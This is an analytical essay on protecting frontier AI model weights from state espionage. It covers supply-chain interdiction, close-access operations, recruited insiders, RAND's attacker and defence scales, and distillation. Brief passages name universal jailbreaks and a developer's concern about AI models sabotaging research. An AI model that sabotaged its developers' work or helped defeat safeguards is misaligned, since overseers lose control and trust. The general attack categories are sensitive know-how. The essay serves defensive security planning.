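# Hardware interdiction, close-access operations and human spies: what breach statistics miss, and what that means for protecting AI model weights

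## The three kinds of operation and the question they raise

Intelligence services steal secrets from computers either by breaking in over a network, often from another country, or by getting physically close. Getting close can mean tampering with equipment on its way to the buyer, sending someone to within reach of the target, or recruiting a person who already works there. Companies and governments publish many statistics about network break-ins, but the physical methods are documented mainly in leaks, court files and archives. This gap in the statistics matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their most valuable possession is a file that a thief can copy, and they have to decide how much to spend protecting it from attacks that hardly appear in the statistics.

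When an attacker steals an employee's password, a monitoring tool can flag the strange login, the company can reset the account and notify its customers, and the incident can then be counted in breach statistics. A router altered in transit leaves much less evidence. The US National Security Agency (NSA) opened network equipment being shipped to foreign buyers and installed hidden access in it. The public learned of this from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, not from a customer's breach report.

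### What a thief of model weights gets

Model weights are the billions of adjustable numbers within an AI model's fixed structure. Training changes them bit by bit until the model performs well. The result is a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of producing a model's weights with the cost of using them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have taken a single graphics processor an estimated several thousand years, and reportedly cost $78 million. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training, data gathering and research. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which at 2024 prices cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs to know the model's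 architecture, the structure the developer fixed before training began. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. The company cannot cancel that copy as it would a stolen password, and it may not notice the theft because its own file is still in place. The thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, run it unmonitored and pass copies to others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, says that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen research idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. By 2024 RAND had already counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently.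 The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. Someone can pass on a good training trick in conversation, but the weights of a frontier model already ran to terabytes in 2024, so security staff have a fair chance of noticing a copy as it crosses the network. They have less of a chance if somebody carries a storage device out of the building.

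### Interdiction, close access and human sources

**Hardware interdiction** means intercepting equipment between seller and buyer, altering it, and sending it on. The alteration is usually an implant, which is hidden hardware, firmware or software that gives an outsider access or information. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which writes security rules for sensitive US government systems, uses "implant" more narrowly, for an electronic device or modification that intercepts signals given off by equipment. Interdiction is one kind of supply chain attack. *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, a paper by Reed, Miller and Popick for the US Defense Department, includes in that category any malicious insertion of hardware, software, firmware or system data. Interdiction requires someone to get hold of the equipment, but many other supply chain attacks need no physical contact. For example,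 an attacker who breaks into a software company over the internet and slips code into its next update has carried out a supply chain attack by remote intrusion.

A **close-access operation** needs a person, or a device that a person has placed, physically near the target. That can mean at a desk inside the building or in a car parked within range of the office Wi-Fi. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes direct access to machines and planted portable devices, and it mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of any computer it is plugged into. It also includes the interception of emanations, the unintended signals that working electronics give off and that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data. To guard against this, governments define a volume of space around sensitive equipment within which they must either judge such eavesdropping impractical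 or have the legal authority to find and remove the eavesdropper's equipment.

A **human source** is a person with access who passes information to an intelligence service or acts on its behalf. Human sources are easily confused with insiders, a term that covers anyone who misuses authorised access. Many insiders have no state behind them, such as an engineer who takes files to a new employer or a resentful administrator. A human source inside a company may do the same things, but an intelligence service chooses what to ask for, pays or threatens the source, and advises on how to avoid getting caught. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and candidate placement, in which the service arranges for someone who already works for it to apply for a job at the target.

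Remote intrusion, by contrast, is an attack over a network with nobody near the target. The boundary blurs soon after an operation starts. A tampered router may send its data out over the internet, and a recruited employee may only plug in a device that hackers abroad then use. The useful test is how the attacker first got in. But an investigator who finds only the outgoing traffic could reasonably record a remote intrusion and leave out the physical step.

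### An older classification

Security agencies drew these lines long before anyone worried about model weights. In the NSA's Information Assurance Technical Framework, guidance from the early 2000s for people protecting government networks, attacks fall into five classes:

- Passive attacks, in which the attacker only monitors communications.
- Active attacks, in which the attacker tries to break through defences or change data, typically over a network.
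- Close-in attacks, which depend on getting physically near a network, system or building.
- Insider attacks, by people with authorised access.
- Distribution attacks, in which someone tampers with hardware or software at the factory or on its way to the customer.

Close-access operations correspond to the close-in class. Interdiction is the part of the distribution class that happens after the equipment leaves the factory, and human sources are the part of the insider class backed by an intelligence service. Three of the five classes in mainstream US guidance from more than twenty years ago therefore cover something other than an attack across a network.

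Official vocabulary has since moved somewhat toward networks. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010) defines an active attack as any attack "that alters a system or data", which is broad enough to include physical tampering. By 2015 the committee had narrowed the term to attacks on the exchange of messages that proves a user's identity to a system. The 2015 glossary also has no entry for close-in attacks. The shift should not be overstated, because the same edition defines supply chain attacks and insider threats. Its entry for the "advanced persistent threat", a well-resourced adversary that pursues its target repeatedly, also lists physical methods and deception alongside cyber methods.

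### How much an attacker can bring

The five classes describe how an attacker gets in, but not who could do it. To address that, RAND built a scale of operational capacity (OC), which measures the resources behind a single operation. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale in 2026.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
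|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; the level also includes lone insiders, with fewer resources but real access |
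| OC4 | 100, from a mix of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for physical operations. OC4 has more people, more time, and things that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure, although budget divided by headcount is $100,000 at both levels. An intelligence service that opens other people's freight in its own country may be acting lawfully, whereas a criminal gang would risk prison. OC4 is also the first level at which RAND's definition of the team includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations.

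Human sources are hard to place on the scale. An employee who acts alone in stealing weights counts as OC3. If a capable foreign intelligence service recruits the same employee, the theft becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, with professional help at every stage. A developer prepared for the first case may not be prepared for the second.

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also thought hardware supply chain compromise much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. They rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible at every level, but they were judging the theft of research ideas, which an employee can reveal in conversation. That rating doesn't automatically apply to model weights, because terabytes of data can't be passed on that way.

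RAND pairs the scale with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a set of defences meant to stop attackers at the matching level of capacity. RAND is less confident about the top of the range. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### Rare or merely unseen

RAND's definitions also include rough frequencies. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. These figures estimate capacity and count remote intrusions together with other operations, so they don't show how often a state actually tampers with a shipment or recruits an engineer. Incident datasets, the collections of recorded cases behind breach statistics, don't settle that question either, because they contain very few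 such operations and a low count has two possible explanations.

A dataset can include only the operations that somebody discovered and was able to record. The chance of that happening is the detection probability, and the expected number of recorded cases is the number of operations multiplied by it. One would expect three recorded cases from four operations with a detection probability of 75%, but also from 300 operations with a detection probability of 1%. A developer would want quite different defences in these two situations, but cannot tell them apart from the count alone.

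Both explanations are plausible. Physical operations put people at risk of arrest and usually reach one target at a time, so a state has good reason to prefer hacking from home whenever that works. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Expert opinion does not settle which explanation is right, because RAND's interviewees largely agreed on how feasible ordinary digital attacks were but gave widely varying answers about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence.

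The US government faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. *NSTISSAM INFOSEC/1-99*, a federal advisory on insiders, ranks people with legitimate access as the greatest potential threat to government information systems. That ranking can't have been based on a reliable count, because the advisory also says that data on the extent of insider abuse is "sketchy", that most incidents probably never get reported outside the organisation concerned, and that no central repository of investigations exists.

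A company can do itself serious harm by protecting model weights too much or too little. Strong protection against states changes how a company works. For research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate the top two security levels with isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect the strain to be milder for weights, which can be kept in one well-guarded place, but still considerable. Taking these measures against attacks that almost never happen would waste money and slow the company's research, but skipping them because the statistics look reassuring could lead to a theft that the company can't reverse and may never discover.

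If an attack is clearly possible but almost absent from the data, is it rare or just unseen, and what should a defender of model weights do before anyone knows? Some planners start from the attacks on record and ask for evidence before they spend on defenses against anything else. Others start from what a capable state could do and find little reassurance in how few attacks are on record.

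## The case for planning from recorded attacks

A security team that plans from recorded attacks looks at how intruders got into organisations like its own, works out which methods did the most damage overall, and pays for defences in that order. It may accept that states tamper with shipments and recruit employees, but it wants evidence that they do so often, or to similar companies, before spending much to stop them. The best recent support for this approach came in November 2026 from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that advises organisations on cyber security and helps manage serious incidents.

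### What the NCSC saw in late 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These tools, designed for companies to test their own defences, set AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. The agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its conclusion that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But they cost little to run and searched faster and more thoroughly than people, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes.

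The number of attacks rose sharply, but the defences worth buying stayed much the same, which is encouraging for a planner who relies on recorded attacks.

However, the NCSC was talking only about the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Martin adds that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that the agency expects this may change if later ones prioritise stealth. So the statement covers some of the most visible attacks. A developer can learn very little from it about how often anyone alters a router in transit, and incident datasets also have gaps on that point.

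The record of attacks also changed quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record rates of software patching since that warning but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC had seen a marked rise. By the start of December, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The alliance had based its June warning on what the models could do, while anyone relying on recorded attacks would have seen no reason to hurry that summer.

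### Limited money and staff

Security teams never have enough people. An engineer who spends a month shielding a server room against eavesdroppers can't use that month to remove old passwords, which are how many intruders get in. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at an event hosted by RUSI, a London defence think tank, that far too many significant incidents still happen because organisations don't have the fundamentals in place (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

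Security researchers can get their priorities wrong in the same way. James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, complained about this in *This World of Ours* (2014), a comic essay for the computing association USENIX. He mocks colleagues who worry about someone taking over a pacemaker with a garage door opener and a crisp tube, while ordinary people still lack an easy way to create strong passwords they can remember.

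Frontier AI developers face the same trade-off. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 it delayed the first phase of its experimental projects on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to use those resources to speed up a broad programme of ordinary hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right.

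All of this is a good reason to do the basics first. But for a developer that has already done them, the record of break-ins at organisations that skipped them is a poor guide to what to buy next. The trade-off is also less severe than it looks, because some measures work against both kinds of attack. Requiring a colleague's approval for any access to the weights, for example, hinders both a hacker with a stolen password and an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

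### Cheap routes and the risk of arrest

Intelligence services have limited budgets, and there is plenty of evidence that states use ordinary methods when these work. Horne said that the NCSC managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. That is roughly 150 incidents, so states do appear in the record. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, which the NCSC identified as the main AI attack framework at the moment. Artex was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

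AI probably strengthens this argument. It has made remote intrusion cheaper and faster, but has done much less to reduce the cost of putting an intelligence officer in a car park outside an office. If states choose their methods by cost, they now have more reason than before to attack remotely.

Hacking from the attacker's own country is also safer, because the hacker runs little risk of arrest. An officer near the target can be caught with equipment that shows investigators how the intelligence service works, and the arrest may cause a diplomatic row. A service would therefore save close-access operations for a few targets that it badly wants and can't reach in any other way.

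However, frontier AI developers may well be among those few targets. States prefer the easier route only while it works, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has sent officers to work at close range after remote attempts failed. Horne's figures are a good guide to how states get into organisations with weak defences, but they don't show what the same states would do about a company that had fixed the usual weaknesses.

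The risk of arrest also varies between the three kinds of operation. It seriously deters close-access work abroad, but hardly applies to a service that legally opens freight in its own country. With a human source, the employee who takes the files bears much of the risk, while the officer in charge can stay in another country. So the argument supports spending less on defence against close-access operations by foreign officers, but it is a much weaker reason for a developer to worry less about its suppliers and staff.

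### A threat that nobody can disprove

Suppose a consultant tells a developer that foreign services have probably tampered with its hardware. Inspectors check its servers and find nothing, but the consultant replies that a good implant is hard to find and recommends a more expensive inspection. No result would count against the consultant's claim. The same reasoning could justify shielded rooms, a ban on foreign travel and background checks on caterers, so a company that accepts it has no clear point at which to stop spending. People who sell security or run security departments also have an interest in making the claim.

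This objection is serious, and anyone who argues from hidden attacks should answer it. Part of the answer is that some secret operations come out years later through leaks, trials, defectors or archives. If physical operations were common in a given period, some of them should turn up in those sources, and if hardly any do, the claim that they were common is weaker.

A planner can also ask anyone who claims that many operations went unrecorded how likely each one was to be discovered. If each had a 10% chance of discovery, independently of the others, 30 operations would leave no recorded case only about 4% of the time, so an empty record would be fairly good evidence that there weren't that many. If the chance were 1%, 30 operations would leave no recorded case about 74% of the time, and an empty record would be very weak evidence. The claim is therefore testable if the person making it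 will commit to a detection probability and give reasons for it, and a planner is right to refuse money to somebody who won't.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

Another argument, specific to AI, is that China-based companies already get much of what they want from US models through distillation, without stealing any weights. A company sends a very large number of requests to a stronger model, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to respond in a similar way. Distillation is a normal research technique that many developers use on their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

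The main public account is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA (the US government's cyber defence agency) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

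The methods are much cheaper than espionage. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also use resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the US companies' regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. When a provider blocks one path, software switches to another. The agencies say these methods greatly shorten development and reduce its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained this way.

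The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025, so some of its details need care. The general picture doesn't depend on those two entries.

China's intelligence services may still have reason to risk an officer or a valuable source to get the weights, even if a few thousand subscriptions can provide this much. In several ways, distillation doesn't yield what the weights would.

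A distiller copies a model's behaviour on the kinds of request it sends. The agencies list legal work and agentic functions for DeepSeek, and software engineering and mathematics for Moonshot. The distiller also needs a capable model of its own, and the chips and engineers to train it. Someone who steals the weights has the whole original model and can skip that work.

Distillation also works only on models that the attacker can query. A developer may use its newest model internally for months before outsiders have access to it, and during that time theft is the only way to get it. The answers a distiller collects have passed through the developer's safeguards, so the material the developer works hardest to block, such as help with biological weapons, is the hardest to extract. Someone who steals the weights can instead train the safeguards out of them.

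Developers can also fight distillation as it happens. The agencies advise them to watch for accounts with unusual usage patterns, share what they find with other providers, and subtly change the answers suspected distillers receive so that the data is less useful. None of this helps once someone has copied the weights. The thief can even distil the stolen model into others, without usage limits or monitoring.

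Distillation probably reduces the demand for theft, mainly among companies that want a competitive product soon. It is a much weaker substitute for theft when a state wants an unreleased model, or wants to use a model for something its developer forbids. The agencies describe distillation as an attempt to close a gap with US models, which suggests that the gap remained and was still worth closing by other means. If the agencies' countermeasures work, distillation will become harder, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

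### Mickens's two kinds of adversary

Planners who work from recorded attacks often add that doing anything else would be pointless, because nobody can keep out a top intelligence service. The best-known version of this argument is an essay by Mickens, which divides adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. Strong passwords will stop an ex-partner who wants to read your email, and for organised criminals you also need the sense not to click on suspicious advertisements. Against the Mossad, Mickens suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, but says these won't work either.

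The serious argument behind the jokes is that elaborate precautions waste money, because they add nothing against attackers whom ordinary precautions would stop and will fail against any who are stronger.

Mickens does not doubt that a top intelligence service would use physical methods. His essay jokes about a tampered device, saying that encrypted web connections don't bother the Mossad because it will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. People who worry about interdiction agree with Mickens about what such a service might do, but disagree with him about whether a defender can do anything about it.

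The argument works only if no threats fall between the two kinds of adversary, but a frontier AI developer faces many that do. RAND estimates that leading states can run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones. If only an OC5 operation could reach a developer's weights, they would be safe from most of those states' operations, even if the developer could not stop the rest. RAND is also somewhat more optimistic than Mickens about defending against OC5 operations.

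Mickens was writing for people who want to protect their email, and for them the advice is sensible. They have no security staff, and no state is likely to spend millions of dollars on them. A frontier developer has a large budget and model weights that a state might well spend that much to steal. It would also gain from learning about a theft after the fact, since it could then warn its government and plan for a rival who has the model.

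### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's security commitments show how these arguments apply in practice. As of late 2026, they are set out in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. For each of several levels of AI capability, the policy separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors. Three of these levels are directly relevant to the theft of weights.

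| What the models can do | Attackers the industry should be able to stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams, including opportunistic thieves of weights | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced groups, with security roughly at SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
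| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive; security roughly at SL4 | Research on extreme security, close monitoring of its own AI development, and published risk reports |

Top-tier states and malicious insiders appear in the recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to stop them. It argues that if one careful developer paused to build such defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

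Even Anthropic's recommendations stop at SL4, one level below RAND's highest. But Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, which could require more than SL4.

Anthropic has narrowed its commitments on insiders over time. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is the set of protections that the company applies to its most powerful models. An earlier version of its policy required ASL-3 security to provide high protection against "non-state attackers" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders, and to sophisticated insiders with no state behind them. The standard therefore does not cover an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The current policy keeps the ASL-3 protections and mentions the exclusion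 only in its changelog.

Anthropic's reasons for the change had little to do with how often such people appear in breach statistics. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves. It also argued that too few employees would be capable of stealing a model to affect the level of risk much. This is its weakest point, because one employee is enough to steal a model. Its argument also covers only the dangers for which it wrote the standard, and a state that stole the weights for its own use would cause a different kind of harm.

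A company can leave an attacker out of scope and still have defences against that attacker. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the measures it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, in a description it calls non-binding. They include buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers, sweeping offices for surveillance devices and intruders, hiring testers to attempt physical break-ins, setting up an insider threat programme, and using fake model weights that would reveal a thief. A company that planned only from recorded break-ins would probably have left some of these out.

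Physical security has still tended to come second. Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that the world's best-resourced attackers might target it "at some point in the future". By October it had prototyped its main systems under extreme security, including work towards isolating them from outside networks. It had not focused on physical controls to match, "in favor of other work", but it did add goals for the physical security of datacentres, as it was building more of its own.

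In the same roadmap, Anthropic says that its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which its recommendations call for defences against top-tier states. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements in its broad hardening programme by 1 July 2027.

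## The case for planning from what states can do

Other planners start by asking what a well-funded, determined intelligence service could do to get a company's model weights, and which of those things the company could stop. The shortage of recorded cases does little to reassure them, because a successful operation usually leaves nothing to record. Advisers to the US military were planning this way more than a decade before RAND applied the approach to AI.

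### Six tiers of attacker

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) shows how the approach works. The board is a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force of 24 people spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from officials and practitioners. It sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources:

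- Tiers I and II mainly exploit weaknesses that are already known.
- Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new weaknesses.
- Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses, even in systems that are otherwise well protected.

The board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top two tiers. It was especially worried about a "full spectrum" adversary, which combines hacking with all its other military and intelligence capabilities. It recommended protecting US nuclear forces against such an attack and named supply chains and insiders among the possible ways in.

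Planted weaknesses are also very hard to find. The board's example was a Soviet operation that bugged typewriters in US diplomatic buildings. The United States discovered it only because a partner intelligence service tipped it off. The board thought that systematically searching complex equipment for such weaknesses would be too expensive to be practical.

According to the Defense Science Board, top-tier attackers usually try lower-tier methods first, to avoid exposing their best ones. If so, incident datasets reflect victims' defences as well as attackers' abilities. A state that can get into most organisations with a stolen password doesn't need to tamper with their routers, so the datasets mostly record breaches that used stolen passwords. They contain much less about attacks on the few organisations where stolen passwords don't work.

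The board wanted the strongest protection for nuclear forces and a limited set of conventional forces, which would be separated from the rest, because defending every system against the most advanced threats was "neither feasible nor affordable". This partly answers the objection that planning from capabilities gives a company no clear point at which to stop spending. A company can limit its strongest protection to a short list of assets it must not lose. For a frontier developer, that list would include model weights but probably not most email.

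The board relied heavily on deterrence against the top two tiers, but deterrence is much less useful to a company. A developer can't threaten a foreign state, and its government can't retaliate for a theft that nobody notices. The board itself said that adversaries who infiltrated US systems had been "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred".

The tiers also don't measure how often attacks happen. The board looked for measurements that could guide spending on cyber security and found none in industry, universities or government. It warned that a cyber attack could threaten the country's existence, much as a nuclear attack could. No such attack has followed. Perhaps deterrence worked, or perhaps the board overestimated the danger, but we can't tell which from a scale of capabilities.

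### How RAND chose its 38 attacks

For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and six were government national security staff who specialised in the subject. The rest came from the security industry, had formerly worked at frontier AI organisations, or studied insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 "attack vectors", methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Fifteen of the 38 involve physical access, supply chains or human intelligence.

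RAND listed most methods because it found public evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real system. It also included some methods, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely. It included a few advanced methods without public evidence because several experts testified that states had used them, and for these it described the closest public parallel it could find.

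The obvious objection to the third rule is that readers can't check the testimony. Several experts may also be repeating the same classified report, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. But a list that left out every secret method would be least reliable for the attackers who are best at keeping their methods secret.

The rule also matters less than it might seem. RAND says that attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods in the real world, so the claim that states can use them rests mostly on public cases. Testimony is far more important to the claim that states use them often.

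### What the scores mean

The experts then estimated how likely each method was to succeed for an attacker at each level of operational capacity. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, for more than 80%. These are RAND's scores for the main physical, supply chain and human methods, with two common forms of hacking at the end for comparison.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
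|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks, including interception of emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
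| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing employees or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion of employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the service's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| *Attacking software that lacks available updates* | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
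| *Tricking employees, for example with fake emails* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Bribery and planted devices score only one point below the two hacking methods at OC4, the level of a standard operation by a leading state, so the experts evidently did not regard them as exotic.

The full table also shows where states differ most from other attackers. Nine methods score 1 at every level up to OC3 but higher at OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). Seven of the nine involve physical access, side channels or human intelligence. If a company has prepared well for criminals and then attracts a state's interest, most of its new problems will therefore probably be outside ordinary network security. Bribery would not be a new problem, because it already scores 4 at OC3.

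The scores don't measure the chance that a state will steal a frontier developer's weights. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with basic defences, and a serious developer should do better. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it only brought the attacker a step closer. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would succeed only about 34% of the time.

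The experts considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of a method, including the risk of arrest. But they assumed that the attacker wanted the weights and needed that method to get them, so the scores can't show how many such operations take place.

The scores also can't show how feasible hardware interdiction is, because it isn't scored separately. The row for services and equipment covers several kinds of supplier compromise, and its score of 5 at OC4 may mostly reflect how easily states can hack companies that provide software and online services.

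RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level. It put a defence against a given method in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. This means a company should defend against a method once a single operation has more than about a 20% chance of success. That threshold isn't especially cautious for a loss that can't be reversed, because at least one of five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance, would succeed about 67% of the time.

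The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for how often anyone makes the attempt. Applied literally, it would require an SL5 company to withstand a military takeover, which scores 2 at OC5. RAND adjusted the levels after several rounds of discussion with the experts. For example, planted devices score 2 even for amateurs, but routine sweeps to find them don't appear until SL3.

### Why recorded cases may understate the threat

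RAND thinks that relying only on detected operations would lead people to systematically underestimate advanced attacks. Its most direct evidence comes from national security experts, who said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If these experts had inside knowledge of operations, they were unusually well placed to compare what happened with what became public.

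But the experts' statement doesn't separate attacks that nobody detected from attacks that the victim or a government detected and didn't disclose. It was also about state attacks in general, so it doesn't show whether physical operations stay secret more often than remote ones.

A second reason is that states sometimes have methods that outsiders don't know exist. When researchers publicly discovered differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, it was powerful enough to undermine most of the ciphers then in use. IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it then. Someone who judged codebreakers in 1980 by their published techniques would have badly underestimated the NSA. This applies less directly to physical operations, since bribing an engineer requires no secret technique, but it may well apply to implants and to the interception of emanations.

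RAND also points to the size of state programmes. It cites *Washington Post* reports from 2013 that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, both physical and digital. These numbers suggest that advanced operations are not rare. But the implant figure doesn't separate physical implants from software, which is much easier to install at that scale.

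### The cost of the next operation

RAND argues that the common practice of judging an attack's feasibility by its cost from scratch is misleading for states. An analyst might estimate, for example, that it takes $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. But states build such capabilities once, maintain them and use them many times, so what matters to them is the marginal cost of each further operation.

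Suppose an intelligence service spends $20 million learning to alter a common type of server without leaving visible traces, and each further alteration costs $50,000. Once the service has that capability, altering another server falls well within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. An analyst who counted the whole $20 million against that one target would wrongly put the attack beyond that budget.

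This weakens the argument that states will prefer remote intrusion because it is cheap. Remote intrusion is probably still cheaper in most cases, but the difference may be small for an intelligence service that already has the people and equipment.

The argument is strongest for interdiction, where a service can reuse its designs, its technicians and its legal power to open freight. It is weaker for human sources, because even a service with experienced recruiters has to find and win over a new person at each company. It is weakest for close-access operations abroad, because officers risk arrest on every operation.

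Any use of a reusable capability may reveal it. RAND makes this point about zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and the same is true of implants. If a victim finds one, the intelligence service may lose its access to every other target where it has used the same design. So a state won't necessarily use its best tools freely, even when reusing them costs little.

### The 2026 successor

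In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the follow-up report on research ideas, or "algorithmic insights". They consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, and also conducted eight interviews. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the earlier framework, and the six new ones matter more for ideas than for weights, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

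The participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. They rated it highly feasible even for amateurs, whereas bribery and extortion score only 1 at OC1 and OC2 in the 2024 table. Much of the difference probably comes from what is being stolen, since an employee can give away an idea in conversation but not a set of weights.

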